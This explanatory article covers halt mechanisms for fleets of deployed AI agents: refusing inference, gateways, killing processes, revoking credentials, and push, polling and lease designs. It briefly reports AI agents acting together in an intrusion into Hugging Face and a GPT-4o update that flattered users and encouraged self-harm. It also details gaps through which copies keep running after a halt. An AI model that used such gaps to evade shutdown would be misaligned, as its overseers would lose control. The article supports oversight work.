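# Fleet-wide halt mechanisms for deployed AI agents

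## What a fleet of AI agents is and what it means to stop one

A fleet-wide halt is an action meant to stop every running copy of one AI agent at once, wherever the copies run. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account, so that it can work towards a goal in many steps with little supervision. Very many copies of a popular agent run at the same time, each on its own job for its own user, and together they make up the fleet, whoever operates them. Large AI systems run across many computers, so "There's no single plug to pull," as Axios put it in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Journalists and legislators still usually call the means of stopping a fleet a "kill switch", although the term suggests one switch in one place.

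### How one model becomes many copies

The core of an AI agent is a file of weights, the billions of numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights do nothing until a company loads them onto inference servers, which are computers with specialised chips. Inference is running the model to produce its next output, and without it an agent cannot choose another step. One loaded set of weights can answer requests from many unrelated users. Two copies of an agent differ in their task and context, meaning the instructions, results and earlier steps sent to the model with each request. Starting another copy therefore requires a new session, but usually not another set of weights.

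The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, uses "scaffolding" for much the same thing.) Anthropic's guide *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes a loop in which the harness prompts the model for the next step, runs the tool the model picks, feeds the result back and repeats. The agent also needs credentials to act on anything beyond its own machine. These are the keys and tokens that give access to a mailbox, a code repository or a payment account.

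In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law has dealt with halting dangerous machines, Perez (2026) points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. Whatever the model writes, including a refusal to stop, has no effect until that program carries it out. The program is conventional software, so someone who controls it can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection regardless of what the model produces.

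An agent's parts can run in separate places. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company rebuilt its hosted agent service to separate them. The first version ran everything in one container, an isolated environment on a server, so the session was lost if the container failed. The later version runs the harness apart from the sandbox, the workspace where the agent runs code and edits files. Credentials are kept where the sandbox can't access them, many of them in a separate vault, and every model call, tool call and result is written to a log outside both the harness and the sandbox. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event, and if the sandbox fails, the model can request another.

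Restarting failed agents automatically makes a service more reliable, but it also makes the agents harder to halt. If an operator kills one process, the surrounding service will restart it a moment later, so the halt order has to reach whatever does the restarting.

A copy of an agent may also hand part of its job to a sub-agent, schedule a task for later or launch a program that runs by itself. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, warns that stopping the agent does not necessarily stop any of these. Saved instructions and shared memory can also keep affecting other agents after the original run has ended. Lu proposes that the environment record everything each agent starts or delegates, so that a shutdown controller can work through the record. The proposal is meant for test environments, which the evaluators control. Such a record is presumably harder to keep complete when an agent works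 in its users' own accounts.

### Whose machines the copies run on

Some agents, such as Meta's personal agent Muse, run entirely on their provider's machines. According to *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026), each user's Muse has its own virtual computer in the cloud, which also stores the credentials for the user's connected services, and Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. On 21 October 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). This figure doesn't show how many copies of Muse are running at any one moment, but it gives an idea of the size of fleet that a halt might now have to cover.

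The provider can reach every part of this kind of agent: the inference, the harness, the virtual computer and the stored credentials. Meta has announced a variant that will encrypt the whole virtual computer with a key that only the user holds. Meta could presumably still switch off such a machine, but it could not see what the copy was doing when it stopped.

Many businesses run the harness themselves and buy only the inference. Their agent then sends a request to the provider's model at every step. The provider can refuse those requests, which prevents the copy from taking its next step. But the provider cannot delete a scheduled task on the customer's server, stop a program that the copy launched there last week, or cancel a token that the customer issued. Some arrangements split these roles differently. For example, Anthropic lets customers of its hosted service keep the sandbox on their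 own infrastructure while Anthropic runs the harness.

Open-weight models are different again, because anyone can download them and run them with any harness on any suitable machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month. A developer can stop offering weights for download but has no reliable way to prevent people from using copies they have already downloaded.

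| Deployment | Who runs inference | Who runs the harness | What the model's provider can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the provider | Provider | Provider | Inference, harness, sandbox and stored credentials |
| Customer-run harness | Provider | Customer | Inference only |
| Downloaded open weights | Whoever downloaded them | Whoever downloaded them | Nothing outside its own servers |

The difference in reach partly explains why experts seem to disagree so widely about how hard a kill switch is. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable. He called doing the same on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do". A large fleet is not necessarily hard to stop, since ten million copies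 hosted on one company's servers are probably easier to stop than a few hundred on strangers' computers.

### Why stop every copy

The argument for stopping a whole fleet when one copy misbehaves is that the copies share weights. A web page that misleads one copy will often mislead others that read it, and a flaw from training is present in all of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that because only well-resourced companies can afford to build leading models, large numbers of agents across the industry will probably run on a few similar models and share their failure modes and security vulnerabilities.

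*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how strongly agents' failures are correlated. The main experiment ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another, and varied whether the two agents ran on the same model. Fixed rules, rather than a model, scored the results. When both agents ran on mistral-small-24b, a fairly small model, both failed on 90.0 per cent of the missions on which at least one failed. The odds of one agent failing were roughly 780 times as high when the other failed as when it did not. Running one of the agents on a different model weakened the correlation significantly, but choosing that model from another vendor made no further measurable difference.

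The 90 per cent figure comes from pairs of agents that faced the same mission, with the second working from what the first had handed over. Copies in a fleet mostly do unrelated jobs, so the figure does not mean that nine copies in ten go wrong whenever one does. The comparison with mixed pairs is more useful here, because those pairs also had the handoff but failed together less often. It supports the narrower claim that when a trap catches one copy of a model, that is strong evidence that it will catch a second copy that encounters it.

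Many faults affect only one copy of an agent. A user may have given that copy a bad instruction, or a file that no other copy has opened, and then stopping that copy is enough. Axios describes a commercial tool from Salesforce that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, an entire company account. A fleet-wide halt makes sense when the fault lies in something all the copies share, when nobody can yet tell whether it does, or when copies are acting together, as some 700 OpenAI agents did, by Perez's account, in the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face.

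### Halting, pausing, throttling, rolling back, withdrawing

Halting a fleet ends the activity of all its running copies. Pausing it stops each copy and saves its context so that it can continue later, which sessions in Anthropic's hosted service can already do. Throttling slows the copies without stopping them, for instance by limiting how fast the servers answer. A rollback replaces the current model with an earlier version while the service keeps running, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A withdrawal makes a model unavailable, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

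Withdrawing a hosted model also halts every copy that is partway through a job, whether or not anyone has prepared the copies for a halt, because their next requests get no answer. After a rollback, the copies keep their credentials and contexts and continue working with older weights. That helps if the flaw arrived with the update. It may not help if the problem is a malicious instruction in a copy's saved context, since the older model will read the same instruction, and a paused copy will read it again when it resumes. Throttling gives investigators more time, but the harm continues at a lower rate.

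The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill that was still in committee in mid-September, would put such distinctions into law. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. It would also have the government consider a graduated scale of measures for credible risks, including throttling, disabling a single capability, suspending the system, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill lists stopping inference and shutting down as separate actions but doesn't define the difference. The two may be nearly the same for a company that hosts its own agent. They are very different when a customer runs the harness, because the provider can stop inference but can't carry out all of a shutdown.

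### What makes a halt a good one

How good a halt is depends on four properties, including speed and completeness. Speed is the time from the order to the last action by any copy of the agent, so a halt that stops most of the fleet in a second but takes a day to stop the rest is slow. Completeness is the share of the fleet that stops, counting the sub-agents, scheduled tasks and programs that the copies have started.

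Safety of the stopped state concerns what the copies leave behind. A stopped system is in a safe state if it does no further harm, and an agent that goes silent is not always in one. Lu notes that if a service must keep operating, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent stops, and that no shutdown can reliably undo a change already made to another organisation's system. Resistance to misuse is how hard it is to trigger the halt without authority or without good reason, and it matters more in a larger fleet because a false order does more damage.

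These properties conflict even in a machine as simple as an escalator, which is one of Perez's cases. The emergency button stops the escalator at once, but the jolt can injure riders. The gentle stop used on ordinary occasions reduces the jolt but takes longer. Anyone present can press the button, which allows both quick rescues and pranks. Washington's transit authority didn't publicise its buttons because it worried about pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

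## Where a stop can act, from the model server to the agent's credentials

To keep working, a copy of an agent needs a model that answers it, a route to that model, a harness running on some machine, a network connection, and credentials that other systems accept. Removing any one of these stops some of what the copy has set going, but rarely all of it. Different parties often control them, so the person who orders a halt may be able to reach only one.

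Take an agent that pays invoices for a company. The company runs the harness on its own server and buys inference from a model provider. At four in the afternoon the agent has three pieces of work under way:

- It has given 40 invoices to a sub-agent, which is checking them against delivery records and approving those that match.
- It has scheduled a short program to run on the company's server at nine the next morning. The program will pay every approved invoice that the company's ledger still lists as unpaid.
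- It is halfway through a payment. The bank has accepted an order to send a supplier £6,000, but the agent has not yet marked that invoice as paid.

If the agent stops now and nobody does anything else, the program will find the invoice still marked unpaid in the morning and pay the supplier a second time.

### Refusing inference

The model's provider can refuse to answer the agent's requests. The refusal takes effect at the agent's next step, often within seconds. It takes longer if the copy is waiting for a slow tool to finish. The provider doesn't need to know where the copies run, because they all come to its servers. This makes refusing inference the one measure that lets a single company stop copies run by thousands of different customers. (It would be possible to go lower still: the Center for a New American Security has proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, as Axios reports.)

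The refusal stops the invoice agent from choosing another step. It also stops the sub-agent, unless the sub-agent runs on another company's model, in which case it keeps approving invoices. But the program scheduled for nine tomorrow is ordinary software that never calls a model, so it will still run and pay the supplier twice. The provider probably doesn't know the program exists. If the agent had chosen to schedule a fresh session of itself instead, the refusal would have stopped that too.

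The effect also depends on how the company built the harness. Some harnesses retry until they get an answer, so the agent may resume its task when the provider lifts the refusal. Others switch to a different provider's model, which is a sensible protection against outages. The agent then continues the same task with any malicious instruction still in its context, as it would after a rollback.

### Blocking the gateway

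Companies can route their agents' requests through a gateway, a relay that logs the traffic and applies the company's rules to it. A company can block agents there without the provider's help, and can block one without stopping the others. The block works about as fast as a refusal at the model server and leaves the same things running. But it has no effect on requests that don't pass through the gateway.

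A gateway can also sit between the harness and the agent's tools. MintMCP's *operational controls* include a single switch that rejects every tool call an organisation sends through the MintMCP gateway. Open sessions fail at their next request. The switch blocks calls made under a person's login as well as an agent's, so employees lose access too.

With its tools blocked, the invoice agent can still get answers from the model but can't act on them. The sub-agent can't approve anything either, provided its calls take the same route. The block comes too late to stop the £6,000 payment. PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway that checks each tool call before passing it on, acknowledges that the gateway can't stop calls it has already forwarded. Marking the invoice as paid is also a tool call, so the block prevents the agent from recording that payment. The program due at nine will still run if it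 connects to the bank directly.

### Killing the process or cutting the network

Whoever runs the machine can kill the agent's process or the container around it, which stops the agent at once, even in the middle of a step. Whether other agents stop too depends on how the operator has arranged them. An operator who gives each agent its own container can kill one without affecting the others. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, argues that on most platforms the only option is to shut down the whole runtime, the shared environment in which the agents execute. It says this takes several minutes and stops every healthy agent along with the faulty one. MuleSoft sells an alternative, so it has an interest in making this argument.

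In the example, killing the agent's container doesn't stop the sub-agent if the sub-agent has its own container. It also doesn't stop the server's scheduler, a separate program that will still start the payment run at nine. A company that runs both the agent and the scheduler can stop them together. *Update agent status*, in Notion's developer documentation, describes a command that disables an agent and stops its triggers from firing.

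Killing a process destroys whatever the agent held only in memory, which here may include a note that an invoice still needs to be marked as paid. A log kept outside the harness, like the one in Anthropic's hosted service, would preserve that note.

The company can instead use a firewall rule to cut the server off from the network. This doesn't require working out what the agent is planning, which Lu counts in favour of such simple controls. If the rule stays in place overnight, the program will start at nine but fail to reach the bank. Cutting the network therefore stops even work that nobody has found yet, as long as it runs on that server. It also cuts off every other service there, and possibly the staff who need to log in and see what happened.

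NVIDIA launched a more selective version in September 2026. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a platform that confines each agent to an isolated sandbox and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Because the hardware is separate, the quarantine presumably still works if something has gone wrong with the software on the agent's own machine.

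Stopping an agent can also set off another program. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Engineers build systems this way on purpose, so that a backup takes over when the main system fails. If the company keeps a standby copy of the invoice agent for this reason, stopping the first copy will start the second.

### Revoking credentials

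The agent can pay and keep records only because the bank and the ledger accept its credentials, and whoever issued those credentials can revoke them. Revocation works wherever the agent is running, and it also works on programs the agent has left behind if they use the same credentials.

How fast a stop works at the credential level depends on the kind of credential. An agent commonly logs in with a long-lived credential and receives a short-lived token to use with other systems. Disabling the agent's account prevents it from getting new tokens but doesn't necessarily cancel the old ones. Okta, which sells login management software, warns administrators that existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless someone revokes them.

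Even explicit revocation may not take effect immediately. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked, so the delay can be as long as the token's lifetime. If the agent received a one-hour bank token at 3.50 and an administrator revokes it at 4.00, such a system will accept it until 4.50. Shorter lifetimes reduce this delay, much as a lease does for permission to run.

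That token will have expired by nine the next morning. If the scheduled program has to log in as the agent to get a new one, the login will fail and the supplier won't be paid twice. But if the agent gave the program a long-lived key of its own, the second payment will go through. MuleSoft has a feature that should leave fewer such keys stored outside a vault. Developers write a reference to a key instead of the key itself, and MuleSoft fetches the key from the vault when an application needs it, holds it only in memory, and wipes it when access is revoked.

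But revocation can also hinder cleanup. The agent was about to mark the invoice as paid, and it can't do that without its ledger credential. Neither can an automatic repair routine that logs in under the agent's identity. Cancelling the order, if the bank still allows it, requires a working bank credential.

The company could revoke the agent's right to send payments first and its right to edit the ledger later, once the ledger is correct. Until then, a possibly compromised agent can still edit the ledger. When nobody yet knows what went wrong, it is safer to revoke everything at once and have a person, or a separate program with its own credentials, correct the ledger. The company needs to have set up those credentials before the emergency.

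### Revoking down a chain of delegation

Whether revoking the agent's key also stops the sub-agent depends on where the sub-agent got its credentials. If the agent passed on its own key, revoking that key stops both. But then nobody can revoke the sub-agent's access alone, and the ledger may not show which of the two approved an invoice. If the company gave the sub-agent an unrelated key, revoking the agent's key has no effect on the sub-agent.

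Derived credentials avoid both problems. When the agent delegates work, the issuing system creates a new credential for the sub-agent, ideally with fewer permissions, and records which credential it came from. These records form a tree, and revoking any credential in it also revokes every credential below it, but no others. By default, revoking a token in HashiCorp's Vault, one of the credential stores that MuleSoft's feature can use, also revokes the tokens created from it.

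If the sub-agent's ledger token and the scheduled program's bank token both derive from the invoice agent's credential, revoking that credential cancels all three, even if everyone has forgotten about the program. The company could also cancel the sub-agent's token alone. If it issued the credentials for all copies of the agent from a single parent credential, it could cut them all off by revoking the parent, but revoking the parent by mistake would also cut them all off.

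The tree only covers credentials that the issuer knows about. If the sub-agent logs in to a supplier's website and the website opens its own session, the supplier may never learn that the original credential was revoked. Blycha and colleagues identify a related gap in the law, where current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company, with rules that software checks as the agent acts. A revocation recorded there might reach other organisations, but only those that consult the registry.

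| Where the stop acts | Who controls it | When it takes effect | The sub-agent | The program due at nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Model's provider | Next request to the model | Stops if it uses the same provider | Runs |
| Gateway to the model | Company using the agent | Next request to the model | Stops if it uses the same gateway | Runs |
| Gateway to the tools | Company using the agent | Next tool call | Cannot act through the gateway | Runs if it connects to the bank directly |
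| Process or container | Whoever runs the machine | At once | Continues if it has its own container | Runs |
| Network | Whoever runs the network | Once the rule is in force | Continues if it runs elsewhere | Starts, but cannot reach the bank |
| Credentials | Whoever issued them | Between at once and the token's full lifetime | Stops if its credentials derive from the agent's | Fails unless it has a separate key |

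None of these measures marks the £6,000 invoice as paid. If nobody knows about the scheduled program, only cutting the network or revoking credentials is likely to prevent the second payment.

### Stopping things in the right order

The measures work better together, but the order matters. Anything set to react when an agent stops responding must be switched off before the agent is stopped. Lu's proposed record of everything each agent has started or delegated is part of a procedure called coordinated shutdown. The shutdown controller uses the record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work.

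For the invoice agent, the controller would delete the scheduled program and disable the standby copy, then stop the sub-agent and the agent. An employee would mark the invoice as paid and review the approvals the sub-agent had already given, since those remain in the ledger. The controller would revoke the agents' credentials without waiting for the employee, who has a separate login.

This procedure depends on good records, and Lu concedes that when they are incomplete, a shutdown may have to interrupt unrelated tasks. It also takes time, during which the agent may still be sending money. Lu partly addresses this delay by postponing the check on whether everything has stopped until after an urgent shutdown. The same reasoning supports blocking the most dangerous action first, here by revoking the right to make payments, and then taking the remaining steps in order. The company still has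 to know beforehand which of its programs will react when the agent stops responding, because there will be no time to find out during the shutdown.

When a fleet is spread over many customers, no one can run the whole procedure. In a fleet-wide halt, the provider would take one quick action, and then its customers would have to carry out thousands of separate clean-ups, some without a plan for one. The provider could warn its customers first so they could prepare, but a misbehaving fleet would keep running in the meantime.

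### What the products sold as kill switches do

Several companies now sell what they call kill switches for AI agents. These products let a business stop agents in its own systems, but they don't stop a model for everyone who uses it.

Okta's version acts on credentials, and an administrator has to operate it by hand. Okta lists three things to disable: the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. When all three are off, the agent can't obtain new tokens. Other agents that get their tokens from the same server will presumably lose access too. Nothing triggers the switch automatically, not even a policy violation or strange behaviour. Okta says automatic triggers are on its roadmap but not in any current release. For now, it advises customers who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the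 staff who respond. How quickly the invoice agent stops therefore depends on how soon someone sees the alert and whether that person remembers to revoke the existing tokens.

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company whose software runs on its customers' computers, launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), customers could use it that day to block an agent's access to models, through CrowdStrike's own gateway or a connected one from another company. CrowdStrike described it more broadly in a press release passage quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026), writing that a defender can "terminate" an agent "where it runs", prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network.

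EconoTimes reports that CrowdStrike was still developing its controls for customers' devices, cloud systems, identities, online applications and browsers, and that it promised termination on devices "soon" without giving a date. In the summary of its blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) likewise presents the launch as control over model access that lays "the foundation for coordinated agent containment". So in early November the product acted at the gateway, and CrowdStrike had only promised control over the process and the agent's credentials. It can deliver promised features quickly, since in September it was still describing the gateway itself as a future feature. Still, a standard notice in one of its earlier press releases advises customers to base their decisions on features that are already available.

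MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch is generally available and also acts mainly at the gateway to the model. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, a page of the product's manual, describes two parts. One monitors agents' traffic and flags suspicious behaviour, such as a leak of personal data. The other blocks an agent's identity once a person has reviewed the flags and chosen to quarantine the agent. If the administrator adds no rules, the monitoring part passes every request along and detects nothing.

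According to MuleSoft's manual, its kill switch works only on gateways that customers manage themselves. It blocks a quarantined agent only at model proxies (the gateway's entry points to models) where an administrator has installed the kill-switch policy, so any proxy without the policy stays open to the agent. In its launch post, MuleSoft promises more broadly that the switch will block the agent at every model proxy at once and that neighbouring agents will also refuse its requests.

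The block also requires an exact match with an agent's identifier. MuleSoft's gateway passes along an agent's identity when that agent hands work to another, which could help an operator trace the delegated work. But MuleSoft also advertises that an operator can halt one agent and "leave everything else running exactly as it was". If the company had registered the invoice agent's sub-agent under a separate identifier, the sub-agent would keep running. Blocking access to a model also doesn't cancel the key that the scheduled program uses at the bank.

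MuleSoft encourages operators to act early, arguing that a mistaken stop loses only a few seconds. According to MuleSoft, a single Restore command returns the agent to the exact state it held before the freeze, with no manual data repair. The invoice agent would need no repair if the company restored it at half past four, because it could mark the invoice as paid and carry on. If the company restored it at ten the next morning, the agent would still be about to record one payment, although the supplier would have received two.

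## Getting the order to every copy

A stop order has to reach the place where the stop takes effect. This is easy when the stop works by refusing inference, because the provider only has to instruct its own servers. But a program that can keep running without the provider's model, such as the invoice agent's scheduled program, can be stopped only if the order reaches the machine running it. In a fleet of a million copies, some of those machines will be out of contact at any given moment.

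The controller, the service that issues the order, can deliver it in three ways. It can push a stop message to every copy. It can wait for each copy to poll it, which means checking in at regular intervals. Or it can grant each copy a lease, a permission to run that expires unless the controller renews it. The choice depends mostly on what should happen when the network fails, since all three methods work otherwise.

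### Push

In a push design, each copy's harness opens a connection to the controller at startup and keeps it open. The harness has to open the connection because firewalls usually block incoming ones. When someone orders a halt, the controller sends a stop message down every open connection. Each harness then stops its copy, either at once or after the copy finishes a step that isn't safe to interrupt.

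Most of the delay comes from sending the messages. If the controller sends S messages a second to N copies, the last message leaves N/S seconds after the order, and the average copy waits about half that long. At 100,000 messages a second, a controller would need 10 seconds to message a million copies, with an average wait of 5 seconds. The connections carry almost no traffic until the order goes out.

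If the network fails, the message doesn't arrive and the copy keeps running. Engineers call this failing open. A copy that stops when it loses contact with its controller fails closed. A copy can lose that contact while its other connections still work. For example, a mistaken firewall rule on the company's server could cut the invoice agent off from the controller but not from the bank, and it would go on paying invoices.

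### Why the sender cannot be sure

The controller can ask each copy to confirm that it has received the order. If no confirmation arrives, the network may have lost the order and the copy is still running, or it may have lost the confirmation and the copy has stopped. The controller can resend the order, but if the network can lose any message, no number of attempts guarantees a confirmation by a given time.

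Computer scientists know a stricter version of this difficulty as the coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray formalised in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals are camped on separate hilltops above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't move without knowing that the proposal arrived. General B sends the messenger back to confirm but won't move without knowing that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

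*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no plan can work. Suppose one did, and consider the last message that arrives. Its sender attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message gets lost. So the message was unnecessary, and the plan works with one fewer message. Repeating the argument removes every message, leaving a plan under which General B must join an attack that nobody has told him about.

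A halt is less demanding than the generals' attack because the copies don't have to stop simultaneously, and a copy that receives the order can stop without knowing whether the others have. Halpern and Moses point out that weaker goals, such as having everyone act within a known time limit, are often attainable when perfect coordination isn't. Push alone can't guarantee such a limit on a network that loses messages, because a copy that doesn't receive the order keeps running.

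### Polling

In a polling design, each copy's harness contacts the controller every P seconds to check whether the copy may continue. When someone orders a halt, some copies are about to poll and others have just polled, so the delay ranges from zero to P seconds, with a mean of P/2, plus the time to finish any step that the copy can't interrupt. The controller doesn't have to keep a connection open to every copy or know in advance where the copies are. But with N copies, it has to answer N/P requests per second, even when no one has ordered a halt.

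The designer has to decide in advance what a copy does when a poll gets no answer. If it carries on, polling has the same weakness as push, although the copy will pick up the order once the connection returns. If it stops at the first unanswered poll, every brief network fault will interrupt somebody's work. A sensible compromise is to let the copy miss a few polls before it stops. A copy that polls every minute and stops after five minutes without an answer effectively holds a five-minute lease.

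Hosted inference already works like polling that fails closed. Each request for the model's next output doubles as a poll, and a copy that can't reach the model can't choose another step.

### Leases

With a lease, a copy of the agent doesn't need to receive a message to stop. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea so that workstations could keep local copies of files from a central server without ever using an outdated one. (Cary Gray is not the Jim Gray of the two generals problem.) Their lease gives its holder specified rights over something for a limited time.

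In Gray and Cheriton's example, a workstation loads a typesetting program and receives a ten-second lease on the file, during which it can reopen its local copy without checking with the server. If someone wants to install a new version during that time, the server must first get approval from every workstation that holds a lease. If one doesn't answer, the server waits for that workstation's lease to expire before going ahead. The expiry guarantees that the workstation has stopped relying on the old file, even though the server has received no message from it. Gray and Cheriton thought that drawing conclusions from the passage of time, possibly without any communication, had uses well beyond file storage.

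Each copy's harness holds a lease, which is permission to run for L seconds, and contacts the controller every R seconds to renew it. To halt the fleet, the controller stops renewing leases. At that moment, every copy in contact has renewed within the last R seconds, so its remaining lease is between L−R and L. The first copies stop after L−R, the last after L, and the average copy after L−R/2. Copies stop on the same schedule if the controller breaks down, so L−R is also the longest outage the fleet can survive without any copy stopping.

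The limit depends on reasonably accurate clocks. Gray and Cheriton give the lease's effective length for the holder as

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2m_proc) − ε)

where t_s is the length that the server grants, m_prop is the time the message spends travelling, m_proc is the time each end takes to process it, and ε is an allowance for disagreement between the clocks. With leases of several minutes, the message times hardly matter. Clock errors can matter, but only in one direction. If the controller's clock runs fast or a copy's clock runs slow, the copy will still be running when the controller counts it as stopped. A clock that runs 1 per cent slow turns a 300-second lease into one of about 303 seconds. The controller should therefore wait slightly longer than L before treating the fleet as stopped.

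If the harness enforces the lease, anyone who can edit the harness can remove the check. A lease is stronger when another organisation enforces it, as the bank does with the invoice agent's one-hour token.

Gray and Cheriton's measurements suggest that even short leases can eliminate most checking traffic. In their system, a ten-second lease cut file-checking traffic to a tenth of its level without leases, and longer leases saved little more. The savings for a fleet level off similarly. A million copies renewing every second would send a million requests a second. Renewing every minute cuts this to about 16,700, and renewing every five minutes saves only another 13,300.

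The server could also avoid most requests to renew leases. For files that every workstation used and that rarely changed, it could periodically broadcast one message extending everyone's lease, then withdraw a file by leaving it out of the next broadcast. A controller could do the same for a fleet without needing a list of the copies. But it would need another way to stop a single copy, and a broadcast produces no record of which copies received it.

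When a workstation's lease on a file lapses, the workstation only has to check with the server before using the file again, but when an agent's lease lapses, the agent stops working, possibly halfway through a payment. An agent's operator therefore can't say, as Gray and Cheriton could of their system, that failures only slow it down.

### The numbers for a million copies

Suppose a fleet has 1,000,000 copies, each taking one action every 10 seconds, for a total of 100,000 actions a second. Just as someone orders a halt, 1 per cent of the copies, or 10,000, lose contact with the controller but can still reach everything else.

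If the copies poll every 60 seconds and fail open, the average copy in contact runs for 30 seconds after the halt order. The fleet takes about 3 million more actions before all of those copies have stopped. The 10,000 copies out of contact keep running, together taking 1,000 actions a second, until they regain contact or someone finds them.

With leases of 5 minutes renewed every minute, every copy stops, but the average copy runs for another four and a half minutes and the fleet takes about 27 million actions. That is 24 million more than with polling, which missed 1 per cent of the fleet. Those 10,000 copies would need more than six and a half hours to take 24 million actions, so in the short run, at least, leases allow more actions than they prevent.

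Renewing the leases takes about 16,700 requests a second, the same as polling once a minute, so load is no reason to prefer polling. A better reason is that a 5-minute controller outage would stop the entire fleet without a halt order if it ran on leases, while copies that poll and fail open would keep running. The first leased copies would stop after 4 minutes and the last after 5, and restarting them all would cause further problems.

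Combining the two designs removes most of the disadvantage. A renewal request is already a poll, so the controller can reply with an order to stop instead of just declining to renew. Copies in contact with the controller then stop after 30 seconds on average, and the other 10,000 stop when their leases run out, within 5 minutes. The fleet takes about 3.2 million actions before every copy has stopped, and the combined design needs no more requests than either design alone.

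Stop orders also make longer leases practical. To survive an hour's outage, the lease must be an hour longer than the renewal interval, so copies that renew every minute need a 61-minute lease. If the controller could only let leases lapse, the fleet would take about 363 million actions after a halt was called. If the controller can also send stop orders, only the 10,000 copies out of contact run for the full hour, and the total falls to about 6.6 million. Adding push reduces the total further.

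| Design | Average wait for copies in contact | Actions after the order | Copies that run on without contact | Effect of a 5-minute controller outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5 seconds | 0.5 million, plus 3.6 million an hour | 10,000 | Fleet keeps running |
| Polling every minute, fail-open | 30 seconds | 3 million, plus 3.6 million an hour | 10,000 | Fleet keeps running |
| 5-minute lease, left to lapse | 4.5 minutes | 27 million | None | Whole fleet stops |
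| 5-minute lease with stop orders | 30 seconds | 3.2 million | None | Whole fleet stops |
| 61-minute lease with stop orders | 30 seconds | 6.6 million | None | Fleet keeps running |
| 61-minute lease with push | 5 seconds | 4.1 million | None | Fleet keeps running |

These figures assume that a copy can drop what it is doing and, in a bigger simplification, that all actions are alike. In an hour, 10,000 stray copies making payments could do far more harm than the same number tidying spreadsheets. Gray and Cheriton's server could set a different lease length for each file, and a controller could likewise give a much shorter lease to a copy that handles money than to one that writes summaries.

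In the later version of the Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss, a workstation's permission to use its copy of a file never expired. The server notified workstations when a file changed, but if it couldn't reach one, it went ahead anyway, and that workstation might keep using the outdated file. To limit the damage, the designers had workstations poll the server every ten minutes. Polling works once the connection returns, but it doesn't limit how long a disconnected machine can carry on.

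### What happened with web certificates

Versions of all these designs have been tried on the web at a very large scale. A certificate is a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached, say, a bank's real website. If someone steals its secret key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but this protects people only if their browsers receive notice of it.

For years, desktop browsers contacted a certificate's issuer to check whether it had been revoked, and accepted the certificate if they got no answer. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a Chrome developer, compares this to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker who can impersonate a bank's website usually controls the victim's connection, perhaps by running a fake Wi-Fi network. That attacker can also block the check, so the browser accepts the revoked certificate.

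ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) explains why browser makers chose to fail open. Connections to issuers often failed without any attack. For example, hotel Wi-Fi login pages often used a certificate while the network blocked access to the issuer until the guest had logged in, so a browser that required a response from the issuer would have locked the guest out. If all browsers failed closed, an attacker could also take down a large part of the web by overwhelming one issuer's server.

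Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system against 244 certificate configurations in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*. No mobile browser checked for revocation. Every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's own certificate when its revocation status was unavailable. These gaps mattered because issuers had revoked more than 8 per cent of the certificates in the study.

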